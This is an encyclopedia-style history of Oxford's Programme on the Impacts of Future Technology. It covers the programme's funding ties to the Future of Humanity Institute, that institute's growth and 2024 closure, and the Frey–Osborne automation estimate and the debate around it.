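# The end and legacy of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology

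## What the programme was and how its grant ended

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which its members called FutureTech, was a research programme at the University of Oxford that ran from 2011 to 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it, and the Oxford Martin School, a university body that funds research across disciplines, paid for it with a fixed-term grant. Its members studied how technologies still decades away might affect society. They spent much of their time on machine intelligence and on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

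The programme is hard to separate from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), another Oxford group, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and ran until it closed in 2024. While the programme lasted, the two groups shared a director, an office, managers and many ideas. So judging what the programme left behind requires knowing which people and activities its grant paid for.

### One director, one office, separate grants

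The Oxford Martin School began in 2005 with a gift from the futurist James Martin. By 2015 it had put £50m into research and funded 45 teams, according to *Ideas into Action*, the School's report on its first decade. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was one of the earliest of those teams. The School funded it directly until 2012, according to the School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

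The programme had a grant of its own. In March 2009 Martin pledged a further $50m to the School if other donors would match it, and they did, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. That money probably explains why a dozen of the School's teams date from 2010. In August of that year the School approved Bostrom's programme under the working title "Programme on Future Technologies". Its three starting topics were the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change, and existential risks. The Oxford Martin School's announcement, *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (2010), lists Bostrom and Bill Roscoe, who co-directed the School's Institute for the Future of Computing, as joint leaders and the physicist David Deutsch as senior adviser. Roscoe seems to have stopped co-leading the programme early, since the job notices of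 2012 name only Bostrom.

The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* gives a fuller, very broad statement of aims. Researchers were to look thirty, forty or fifty years ahead. They would study a few technologies in detail, such as machine superintelligence (AI that far outstrips human ability), and others more generally, including human enhancement, synthetic biology and surveillance. They would also do theoretical work on how to predict technological change better and how to steer it towards benefits and away from catastrophe.

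On paper, this remit differed from FHI's. The Oxford Martin School's brochure *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, from about 2015, has separate entries for the two groups. FHI's entry lists dangers of every kind, from nuclear war and pandemics to cosmic hazards and worldwide tyranny, while the programme's entry lists technologies. In practice, the two were hard to separate. Both worked in Littlegate House, which Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes as a "labyrinthine office building" full of small university centres. The programme's job notices carried FHI's name in the heading. Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, used "FHI" for both groups when he wrote up its finances in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), so the figures in those notes include the programme.

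### Whom the grant paid

Job notices, CVs and short biographies give a partial list of staff, but the titles in them can mislead. Anders Sandberg, the FHI researcher who later wrote FHI's final report, has been a "James Martin Research Fellow" since 2007, according to the University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg*. That is four years before the programme started, so the title alone doesn't show that someone worked for it. Publication lists are no better a guide, because the School credits some work to both the programme and FHI, including *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk, and papers on constructor theory and the "unilateralist's curse".

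Some affiliations are still fairly clear. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose doctorate was in genome evolution, was the programme's Academic Project Manager from September 2011 to April 2014. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a post as Senior Academic Manager of all of FHI from September 2013, so the two jobs overlapped for some months before the move to Cambridge. The philosopher Vincent Müller was a James Martin Research Fellow from 2011 to 2015, according to FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg's *Prof. Vincent C. Müller*. Those are the years of the grant, and Sandberg says Müller joined because of the programme.

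The economic historian Carl Frey very likely belongs on the list too. The Conversation describes him as a James Martin Research Fellow at FHI, which is weak evidence by itself, but the School puts his paper with Michael Osborne on jobs and computerisation first among the programme's selected research. In February 2012, Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote a notice that Sandberg (2012) forwarded as *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. The position was a fellowship on the socio-economic impacts of technological change, for one year full-time or two years part-time. The subject fits Frey closely, though the notice doesn't show who got the job. Osborne was a collaborator from the Department of Engineering Science, and nothing suggests that the programme paid his salary.

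Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety, was a member of the programme, but the School's grant did not fund his work. He held the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on machine superintelligence, funded by Tamas, a private donor. ISPR Presence News' *Job* (2012) advertised the fellowship as a three-year post within the programme.

Other colleagues in the same corridor drew on different funds:

- Sandberg worked from 2013 on a project about systemic risk that the insurer Amlin paid for.
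- Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, was due to move onto a Leverhulme grant for population ethics, which FHI had just won in April 2014.
- FHI had its own short AI fellowship, running from 30 January to 30 September 2012, which ILLC's *Postdoctoral fellowship Foundations and future of AI Oxford U K* advertised without any mention of the programme. It was to end in the same year as the School's direct grant to FHI.

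FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011, but Sandberg does not give the source of the salary, so Armstrong has to stay unassigned. Deutsch also stays unassigned, as an adviser who may or may not have been paid. Bostrom's salary depends on the events of 2014, described below.

### What it was worth to FHI

Sandberg's final report has the best summary of the money. Like Beckstead, Sandberg counts the programme's grant as FHI income.

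| Source | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| School's first grant to FHI, with extensions | £1.3m | 2006–2012 |
| School's grant through the programme | £1.2m | 2012–2014 |
| Private donor, as a supplement to the programme | £225,000 | not stated |
| Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | before 2016 |

It is unclear whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000. If it does, the listed income totals £4.16m and the programme's £1.2m is 29% of it. If it doesn't, the total is about £4.39m and the share is 27%. Sandberg's rounded split for 2005 to 2016 (60% from the School, 20% from Amlin, 20% from private donors) fits the smaller total slightly better. The programme's share of all FHI's income must have been lower than either figure, because the list leaves out the EU money behind FHI's first big project, on human enhancement, and the research grants that arrived in 2015.

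The unnamed private donor was probably Tamas. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh put the full cost of a researcher at about £77,000 a year, including travel, events and a share of administration. Three years at that rate would cost £231,000, close to the £225,000 Sandberg reports.

The programme mattered a good deal more while it ran than its middling average contribution over a decade suggests. Its £1.2m, spread evenly over four years, comes to £300,000 a year, and the combined annual budget of FHI and the programme was only about £700,000 in 2014.

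### April 2014

That budget figure comes from a conversation Beckstead had with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was then managing both groups, about how much more money FHI could use. Both men worked at FHI. Beckstead warned readers that he might not have been critical enough of his employer, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had good reason to emphasise its need for money, but most of what they discussed was simple accounting.

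The £700,000 directly paid for 12 staff: nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. It also supported four research associates, visitors, conferences and outreach. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV, FHI grew from 5 full-time staff to 16 between 2011 and 2015 and its budget more than doubled, so much of the expansion came before *Superintelligence* was published.

More than 80% of FHI's income came from two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, and it had no guaranteed grant income after the second ended. Reserves and general-purpose funds stood at about £100,000, enough for a little over seven weeks at FHI's rate of spending. FHI had recently run down the reserve to keep two researchers who were between grants, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to add about £50,000 to it for similar gaps in future.

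The August 2015 deadline was more serious, because that project paid Bostrom's salary and what Ó hÉigeartaigh called FHI's core processes: visitors, research associates, conferences, workshops, websites and outreach. FHI had found no replacement funding, and neither the Leverhulme grant nor a small bid to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, then in its final round, would pay Bostrom. The Leverhulme grant would pay for Ord, part of the philosopher Hilary Greaves's time and one new researcher. The bid, if successful, would cover part of Sandberg's salary and half a postdoc for a year.

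Beckstead did not name the two projects, so identifying the one ending in August 2015 as the programme is an inference, though a strong one. The notes list three parts of FHI: its core research, the programme and the Amlin collaboration. The School's direct grant for core research had ended in 2012. Amlin's money ran to 2016, which matches the April 2016 date, and the School's grant to the programme ended in 2015. The amounts also fit. Amlin's £0.9m over roughly three years is £300,000 a year, which together with the programme's £300,000 makes £600,000, or 86% of the budget.

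If that is right, the grant mainly paid for Bostrom's time and for the means for other people to visit, meet and publish. It also came with fairly few restrictions. Beckstead recorded that Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while FHI's other researchers were under "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders.

### The dates, and the question of renewal

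The accounts disagree about the dates. The School says the programme began in 2011 and its grant ended in 2015. Sandberg says FHI secured the money in 2011 and the funding ran from 2012 to 2014. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists his directorship as 2011 to 2014.

The School's dates are more reliable, since it was paying the grant and Müller's fellowship ran to 2015. In a news item about a conference in January 2015, the Future of Humanity Institute still referred to "our research staff from" the programme. The budget also supports the School's dates. Over three years, the grant would come to £400,000 a year, which with Amlin's £300,000 would account for the entire £700,000 and leave nothing to come from Tamas's donation. Sandberg may have counted only the full calendar years between a start in late 2011 and an end in the summer of 2015.

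The School's ten-year report lists the programme as "2011-", with no end date, although it gives end dates for teams that had finished. The report mentions events of September 2015, so either the list was a little out of date or the grant ran for a few months past August.

The programme ended because its funding term was up. The Oxford Martin School described its support as "fixed term funding", and in its ten-year report it called itself a "kickstarter" whose teams should grow into independently funded institutes, freeing the School to fund new teams. The report lists end dates for fifteen teams, which were funded for three to seven years, so the programme's four years were not unusual. The School now lists more than fifty former programmes, including this one and FHI.

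FHI's first grant was extended several times, and the School gave its Institute for Emerging Infections new money in 2012, seven years in. It is not known whether Bostrom asked for an extension or new money. Neither Beckstead's notes nor Sandberg's account of the finances mentions a bid to the School for a second term, and the School gives no reason for the end of the grant.

The School's published criteria suggest that a bid would have been difficult, because research had to be work that "could not have been undertaken without our support" and the group was finding other backers. By 2015 the School was also awarding money through themed competitions. That year's theme was the global commons, and the winning projects dealt with oceans, infectious disease and energy systems.

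## FHI's growth after Superintelligence, and who paid for it

In April 2014 FHI had reserves of about £100,000 and had arranged no funding to pay Bostrom beyond August 2015. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, promised FHI up to £13.4m, about eleven times what the School had put into the programme.

The Oxford Martin School and Sandberg both present the change as a reward for early work on a neglected subject. The School says that *Superintelligence* and other work by members "confirmed the programme as leading the academic field" of AI risk. Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse, where researchers picked an overlooked topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted bright people to it, and moved on to the next topic once the first could survive elsewhere. A less flattering explanation is that Bostrom's book became a bestseller and appealed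 to a very small number of rich people.

### How far the programme can claim the book

Bostrom started writing a book about existential risk in general in 2009, and according to Sandberg the chapter on AI got out of hand. An early manuscript of *Superintelligence* was circulating at an FHI conference by January 2011, so the idea is older than the programme. But much of the writing was done during the programme, when its grant was very probably paying Bostrom's salary, so the School can fairly claim to have paid for a good part of it. During those years an FHI study group also discussed the drafts and wrote papers of its own. Sandberg's lesson from FHI's history is that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than big funding, and the programme's £1.2m is a decent example.

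FHI's conferences are also some evidence of field-building apart from the book. It hosted one on the impacts of advanced AI in December 2012 and another on the philosophy and theory of AI in September 2013, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote. Sandberg gives Müller, one of the programme's fellows, much of the credit for them.

### Musk's $10m

Much of the programme's research staff attended a conference on AI that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. FLI also published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then pledged $10m to FLI for that research.

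The School links the pledge to *Superintelligence*, which Musk had recommended. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* instead attributes it to Musk seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed the letter. Each organisation credits its own work, and both may be right, since the book could have made Musk worry about AI and the letter could have persuaded him that there were scientists worth funding.

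Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives the fullest account of what happened next. FLI invited proposals for about $6m of the money, for research projects and new centres. Musk's terms spread this over three years at $2m a year. This was awkward because applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding, and every project shorter than three years would leave some of the later years' money unallocated.

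Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round applications and decided $6m would not fund all the promising ones. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1m more. They attended the panel's final meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, which was enough to fund all the proposals the panel had judged strongest. The extra money also solved the problem with short projects.

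FLI then announced 37 winning teams and awards of about $7m, keeping the other $4m of Musk's pledge for later. The largest award, $1.5m, was recommended for a centre under Bostrom. This became the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), which FHI shared with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Oxford University's announcement of 1 July, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015), gives the sum as £1m and names both Musk and Open Philanthropy as its funders. It also says the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

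Musk gave the money for the £1m grant to FLI, whose panel chose the centre from competing proposals. FHI shared the grant with Cambridge.

Some press reports made the opposite mistake. Shead (2015), in *Future of Life*, credited Musk with the 37 projects and Open Philanthropy alone with the centre. That can't be right if FLI paid the centre the recommended $1.5m, because Open Philanthropy gave less than that in total. Musk's donation was the only other money in the round, so at least $314,000 of the centre's grant must have come from him, and possibly all of it did. The announcements don't give each donor's share or the split between the two universities.

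Sandberg writes that "FHI researchers" received $1.8m in the same round. The difference probably comes from two smaller awards listed in the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). One went to Owen Cotton-Barratt, to model which AI safety projects deserve priority, and the other to Owain Evans, to study how AI systems could learn people's preferences from their often irrational choices. If the two awards account for the extra $300,000, Sandberg has counted Cambridge's share of the centre as FHI's.

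Even on Sandberg's count, FHI took only a quarter of the round. The rest went to researchers elsewhere, including teams at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and Russell led one of the winning projects. This fits the greenhouse story fairly well. But the 300 teams applied after someone had offered $6m. Open Philanthropy described the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it found noticeably fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI had led it to expect. So the donors were helping to create the field they funded.

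### The later grants

The next large grant came from a public funder, the European Research Council, which gave Bostrom €2m in August 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). The programme's money was probably due to run out that month. The project aimed to improve on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that society should hold back from a possibly dangerous technology until the science is clearer. Bostrom objected that finding out more can itself be dangerous, as with experiments in geoengineering. The project would also deal with uncertainty about ethics, such as how much people today owe to future generations, and test its methods on geoengineering, biotechnology and AI.

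This grant is the best evidence that FHI's money did not all come from a few enthusiasts. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists it under a 2014 call, so Bostrom had probably applied before Musk pledged anything. The grant also seems to have solved FHI's most urgent funding problem, since Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that Bostrom's own work was already funded.

FHI raised £1.4m in new pledges in 2016, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. That year it also won part of a Leverhulme Trust grant for a new AI centre at Cambridge, and a private donor, Luke Ding, offered to pay the philosopher William MacAskill's full salary for five years. After that, Open Philanthropy became by far FHI's largest funder.

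| Grant | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FLI round, apparently including Cambridge's share | 2015 | $1.8m |
| European Research Council | 2015 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | 2017 | £1.62m |
| Open Philanthropy, several areas of work | 2018 | up to £13.43m |

At the exchange rates of the time, Open Philanthropy's two grants make up about 85% of this total. The table leaves out the smaller donors and FHI's part of the Leverhulme grant, but including them would probably not change that share much.

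Sources give different amounts for both of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) lists the 2017 grant as £1,620,452 ($1,995,425), while the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) put it at "roughly £1.7m". FHI may have rounded loosely, or it may have included an earlier grant for hiring the biosecurity specialist Piers Millett, which Open Philanthropy treated as part of the same support.

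The 2018 figures are more confusing because they measure different things. Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* reports a maximum of £13.3m, with £6m committed at the start and the rest dependent on hiring. Open Philanthropy's own grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives a slightly higher maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. It also lists $12,250,810 as "committed to date", a running total last updated in January 2021 and worth between £9m and £10m. Open Philanthropy had therefore committed about eight times the programme's grant by then, rather than the eleven times implied by the maximum.

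### What Open Philanthropy thought it was buying

Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI, investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy. FHI was then spending about £1m a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that arrived irregularly. Open Philanthropy intended £1m of the grant to raise FHI's unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327m, a little over a year's spending. With those reserves, FHI could promise people jobs before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded.

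The case for the grant was mostly about Bostrom. Beckstead considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk by anyone, and he thought a key benefit of the grant was that it might increase Bostrom's output. He also liked the breadth of FHI's researchers and their work with Google DeepMind on technical safety. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions.

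Open Philanthropy's most serious reservation weakens that case. Bostrom himself had produced a substantial fraction of FHI's most influential work, and he already had funding and gave junior researchers little guidance. The value of extra money might therefore "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that twice the money might produce much less than twice the results. Open Philanthropy also thought junior staff lacked a senior researcher to help them choose and carry out projects, FHI had little experience of policy work, and its technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited.

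This is much better evidence of the book's importance than remarks that growth "followed" it, because here a funder gives its own reasons. Beckstead's past at FHI might have made him generous, but it also meant he knew who did the work.

The largest parts of the 2018 awards paid for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research, and Allan Dafoe's AI governance team. None of this work depended on Bostrom writing another book like *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy was by then funding a wider institute, though the book had done a lot to make that institute fundable.

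### Counting the staff

FHI grew to about 24 people in 2016 and peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic. These figures are not directly comparable with the counts from the programme's years. The 2016 figure includes research associates as well as research and support staff. In April 2014 FHI had 12 people on its payroll and four research associates, so on the same basis it grew by about half, from 16 to about 24. Sandberg's peak of around 40 is a count of "staff" and excludes the interns, summer fellows and visitors who also needed desks.

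With that caution, FHI's headcount grew at least as fast, proportionally, in the programme's first years as it did later. It rose from four or five in 2011 to 13 at the end of 2013, and from 24 to 40 over a similar period after 2016. More people were added in the later period, but FHI achieved its earlier growth before *Superintelligence* was published and without the large donors.

### The freeze and the closure

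FHI's growth stopped in 2020. Sandberg says that the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, imposed a freeze on hiring and fundraising that year. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says it shocked FHI. The freeze was especially damaging because Open Philanthropy had made so much of its money conditional on hiring. Sandberg says, without giving a figure, that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent, partly because of the freeze and partly because the faculty already had little administrative capacity for hiring.

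The freeze had exceptions. In 2021 Open Philanthropy granted $3.1m through the university for FHI's early-career researchers, and Ough reports that FHI sometimes negotiated a temporary end to the freeze. Open Philanthropy sent another $400,000, for administration, through an outside charity.

Former staff mostly blame the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and recalls it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the researcher Jan Kulveit was offered philanthropic money to expand a Covid forecasting project, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

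The faculty's side is harder to reconstruct because Chris Timpson, its chair from 2018, declined to speak to Ough. The grievances Ough did uncover sound petty: staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments and forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, leaving the faculty with the bill. But people who had worked hard for FHI also criticised it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, once the programme's manager, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

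Sandberg accepts part of this, listing among FHI's failures its neglect of university politics and its slowness to adopt a more formal structure as it grew. Bureaucracy alone is a poor explanation because, as Ough points out, the Global Priorities Institute coexisted with the same faculty. That institute was also young and studied big questions, but its academic habits were more conventional.

The new money probably worsened FHI's relationship with the faculty that housed it. FHI had become larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Academic grants had forced it to produce the sort of papers that a philosophy department values. Open Philanthropy's money came with fewer obligations, and Ough says the mismatch between FHI and the faculty grew as such funding arrived.

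By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Senior staff discussed joining a college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university altogether, but they valued the connection with Oxford and none of the plans succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason for closing FHI was a lack of operational capacity to manage it. In public the university explained only that it had decided on the closure after one of its regular reviews of academic structures. It acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work.

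### Critics of the donors and the ideas

Some critics suspected other reasons. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* called the ideas around FHI an "interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". It also suggested that Sam Bankman-Fried's disgrace might have changed the university's attitude. Bankman-Fried was a cryptocurrency billionaire and a prominent backer of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff were among those who travelled to the Bahamas, where he was planning large donations. His business collapsed late that year.

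A second scandal followed in January 2023. Bostrom learned that the writer Émile P. Torres had found a 1996 email in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology. Torres and others took the email as support for their argument that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.

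In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but added that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology too. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

FHI's decline began with the freeze, about two years before either scandal, though the scandals may well have made a rescue harder. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure and was told no. Oxford has not contradicted him.

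Musk's support also became a liability. Ough (2025) says in *The Misfit Prodigy* that people later used Musk's enthusiasm against FHI, and the Oxford Times mentioned his money in the first sentence of its report on the closure, nine years after the grant. Open Philanthropy mattered more, since it supplied most of FHI's large grants and shared much of FHI's outlook. Sandberg saw that as an advantage because a sympathetic funder that set few conditions left FHI free to do the work it thought most important. But it also meant that much of FHI's growth depended on one organisation's judgement.

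FHI defended itself in a farewell message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, by saying that leading AI labs, government agencies and specialised research centres now worked on topics once at the margins of a single philosophy department.

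## The jobs research and its successor programme

In January 2015, while the programme's grant was still running, the School announced a new programme on technology and employment under Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. The School did not turn any of the older programme's other research directly into a new programme, so the work on jobs is arguably the most direct legacy, though the case for this rests largely on one working paper from 2013.

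The programme contributed to Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Frey and Osborne thanked the programme and Oxford's engineering department for hosting the "Machines and Employment" workshop, and thanked Bostrom, Dewey, Müller, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Sandberg and Armstrong for suggestions. They also cited Armstrong's research on failed AI predictions when they declined to say how long the technical obstacles would last. But Osborne worked for the engineering department, and the University of Oxford's case study for a national assessment of research, *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, treats the paper as engineering and does not mention the programme.

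### From 70 labels to 47%

Frey and Osborne asked which US jobs computers could take over, given recent progress in machine learning and robotics. Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne argued that, with enough data, computers could now do almost any task outside three difficult areas: handling objects in messy surroundings, creative work, and tasks that need social skills, such as negotiation or care.

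They took job descriptions from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what each occupation involves and the abilities it requires. After matching its 903 entries to official employment figures for 2010, they had 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, about 97% of US employment.

They then labelled 70 of these occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers, choosing only those the group felt most confident about. A job got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in it, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Dishwashers, accountants and taxi drivers got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and waiters got a 0.

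To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine O\*NET ratings that correspond to the three difficult areas:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that gives similar scores to cases with similar characteristics, linked the ratings to the labels. It estimates a score *f* for each occupation and converts it into a probability using the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and higher scores bring the probability closer to 100%. If an occupation resembles none of the labelled ones, its estimate moves towards 50%, so a middling result can mean that there were few similar occupations to learn from.

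Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the rest, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.894 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means it would rank an occupation labelled 1 above one labelled 0 about 89% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.827. The test measures only agreement with the researchers' own opinions about the jobs they found easiest to judge.

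Waiters show how the model's result could differ from the researchers' label. The group had given waiters a 0, but the model allows for mistaken labels, and most occupations with similar ratings had the opposite label. The model therefore gave waiters a probability of 0.94, which corresponds to a score of about 2.75.

| Occupation | Hand label | Estimated probability | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
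| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 | high |
| Heavy truck drivers | none | 0.79 | high |
| Surveyors | 1 | 0.38 | medium |
| Interpreters and translators | none | 0.38 | medium |
| Software developers (applications) | none | 0.04 | low |

In the last step, Frey and Osborne counted the jobs in each risk category. They called an occupation high risk if its probability of computerisation was above 0.7, and put all its workers in that category. Waiters had a probability of 0.94, for example, so all their jobs counted as high risk, rather than 94% of them. By this method, 47% of US employment was at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. A slightly lower cut-off would have raised the high-risk share, since maids (0.69) and janitors (0.66) fall just below 0.7.

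### A prediction or not

The 47% is an estimate of the share of existing jobs that machines could technically do. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also ignored new jobs that technology might create and the possibility that automating some tasks would just free workers to do others.

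"The Future of Employment" was less careful about timing. It described the high-risk jobs as ones that "could be automated relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline.

The Oxford Martin School was much less careful. Its January 2015 announcement said the paper had "predicted 47 per cent of US jobs could be lost to automation" within 20 years. The paper had estimated how many jobs machines might be able to do, not how many people might lose, and had given only a vague "decade or two" for the timing.

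Osborne and Frey (2018) later defended their study in *Automation and the future of work*, insisting that it "wasn't even a prediction" and had said nothing about the pace of automation. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own phrase "decade or two". Frey also told the New Statesman that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". It is probably best described as a conditional forecast with an approximate date.

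Governments still found the number useful, and few working papers reach so many of them. According to the University of Oxford, President Obama's economic advisers matched the scores to wages to argue for more training, and the World Bank extended the analysis to developing countries. The Bank of England used the method to estimate that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk. A BBC web tool that let people look up their own occupation drew two million views in a week. The paper had 7,625 citations by August 2020. The university compiled this list to demonstrate impact, and some of the citations come from critics.

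### The 9% estimate

The best-known challenge came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, three economists in Germany. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they objected that machines usually take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks.

Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which individual workers reported what they did at work. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each American respondent could match several of Frey and Osborne's automation scores. The researchers first gave the possible scores equal weight and estimated how they varied with a worker's tasks and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the scores that best fitted this estimate, and repeated the process until the weights settled. Only 9% of US workers ended up with a probability of automation of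 70% or more, and the average share across 21 countries was also 9%.

Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% chance of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 4% of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. That finding is limited evidence that the job is hard to automate. Cashiers also deal with customers face to face, as Frey and Osborne had pointed out in 2013, and shops had replaced many of them with self-service machines.

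Osborne and Frey's stronger objection was that Arntz and colleagues had used workers' sex, education and income as inputs, as well as their tasks. A female taxi driver with a PhD would therefore seem safer from driverless cars than a man who had driven for decades. Education and income might stand in for differences in tasks that the survey missed, but it is difficult to see why a PhD would protect a taxi driver's job. Osborne and Frey also doubted that truck drivers' work varied enough to explain the gap, and argued that companies would simplify jobs to suit the machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of those in rich countries eventually got tractors.

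A later OECD study left out the demographic variables and put 14% of jobs at high risk. Its median job still had a 48% chance of automation, which suggests that the headline figures exaggerate the disagreement. Both sides class jobs as high risk only if their chance of automation is above 70%, and the task-based method moves many jobs from the extremes into the middle. Some of that movement would happen with any regression, because predictions vary less than the data they are fitted to.

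These studies all relied on the same 70 labels and had no independent evidence of which jobs machines could do. Osborne and Frey defended their model by pointing out that it reproduced those labels well, but they also claimed it was correct where it contradicted the label for waiters. Their evidence was a restaurant chain without waiters that had opened in 2016, though one chain proves very little about an occupation. *Behind the headline number*, an economics working paper, advised readers not to rely on the predictions at all.

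### The forecast in 2026

A decade or two from 2013 means 2023 to 2033, so the period has not yet ended, but there is no sign of job losses near the scale that the School's wording implied. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 148 million US jobs, slightly more than the 143 million in the 2010 figures that Frey and Osborne started from. OpenAI found no simple pattern of displacement in the early evidence. It gave several reasons why a job can survive when AI can do many of its tasks: customers may want a person, institutions may need someone to hold responsible, or lower prices may raise demand. OpenAI sells the technology and has an interest in reassuring people, but Frey and Osborne drew the same distinction between exposure and job loss in 2013.

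Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, predicts that AI will take over many tasks but perhaps not whole jobs, much as Arntz and colleagues argued ten years earlier. Employment may also be the wrong measure of harm. *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage* (Hale, 2026) reports research suggesting that AI might be slowing wage growth without necessarily taking jobs.

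None of this refutes an estimate of what machines could technically do, but the paper's account of which jobs would go first is easier to criticise. It described a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown, and only later a second wave in creative and social work. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has instead worried writers and programmers. The scores for those occupations, 0.04 for both writers and application developers, look particularly poor. Frey and Osborne had anticipated part of this in their text, where they argued that software engineers' work might soon be largely open to automation, but the nine ratings they used in their model could not reflect that argument.

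The two men revised their views in a 2023 paper, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. According to the Oxford Martin School, they concluded that AI might replace people in many virtual settings, which puts jobs that can be done remotely at greater risk. They expected in-person relationships to remain valuable. They also thought generative AI would help less skilled workers, for instance by turning a poor writer into an average one, whereas in their 2013 paper they had expected automation to mainly affect low-paid and less educated workers.

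In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that truck driving would soon be automated. Ten years later they thought generative AI, as it then existed, was less likely to spread in driving than in customer service, because mistakes on the road are much more serious.

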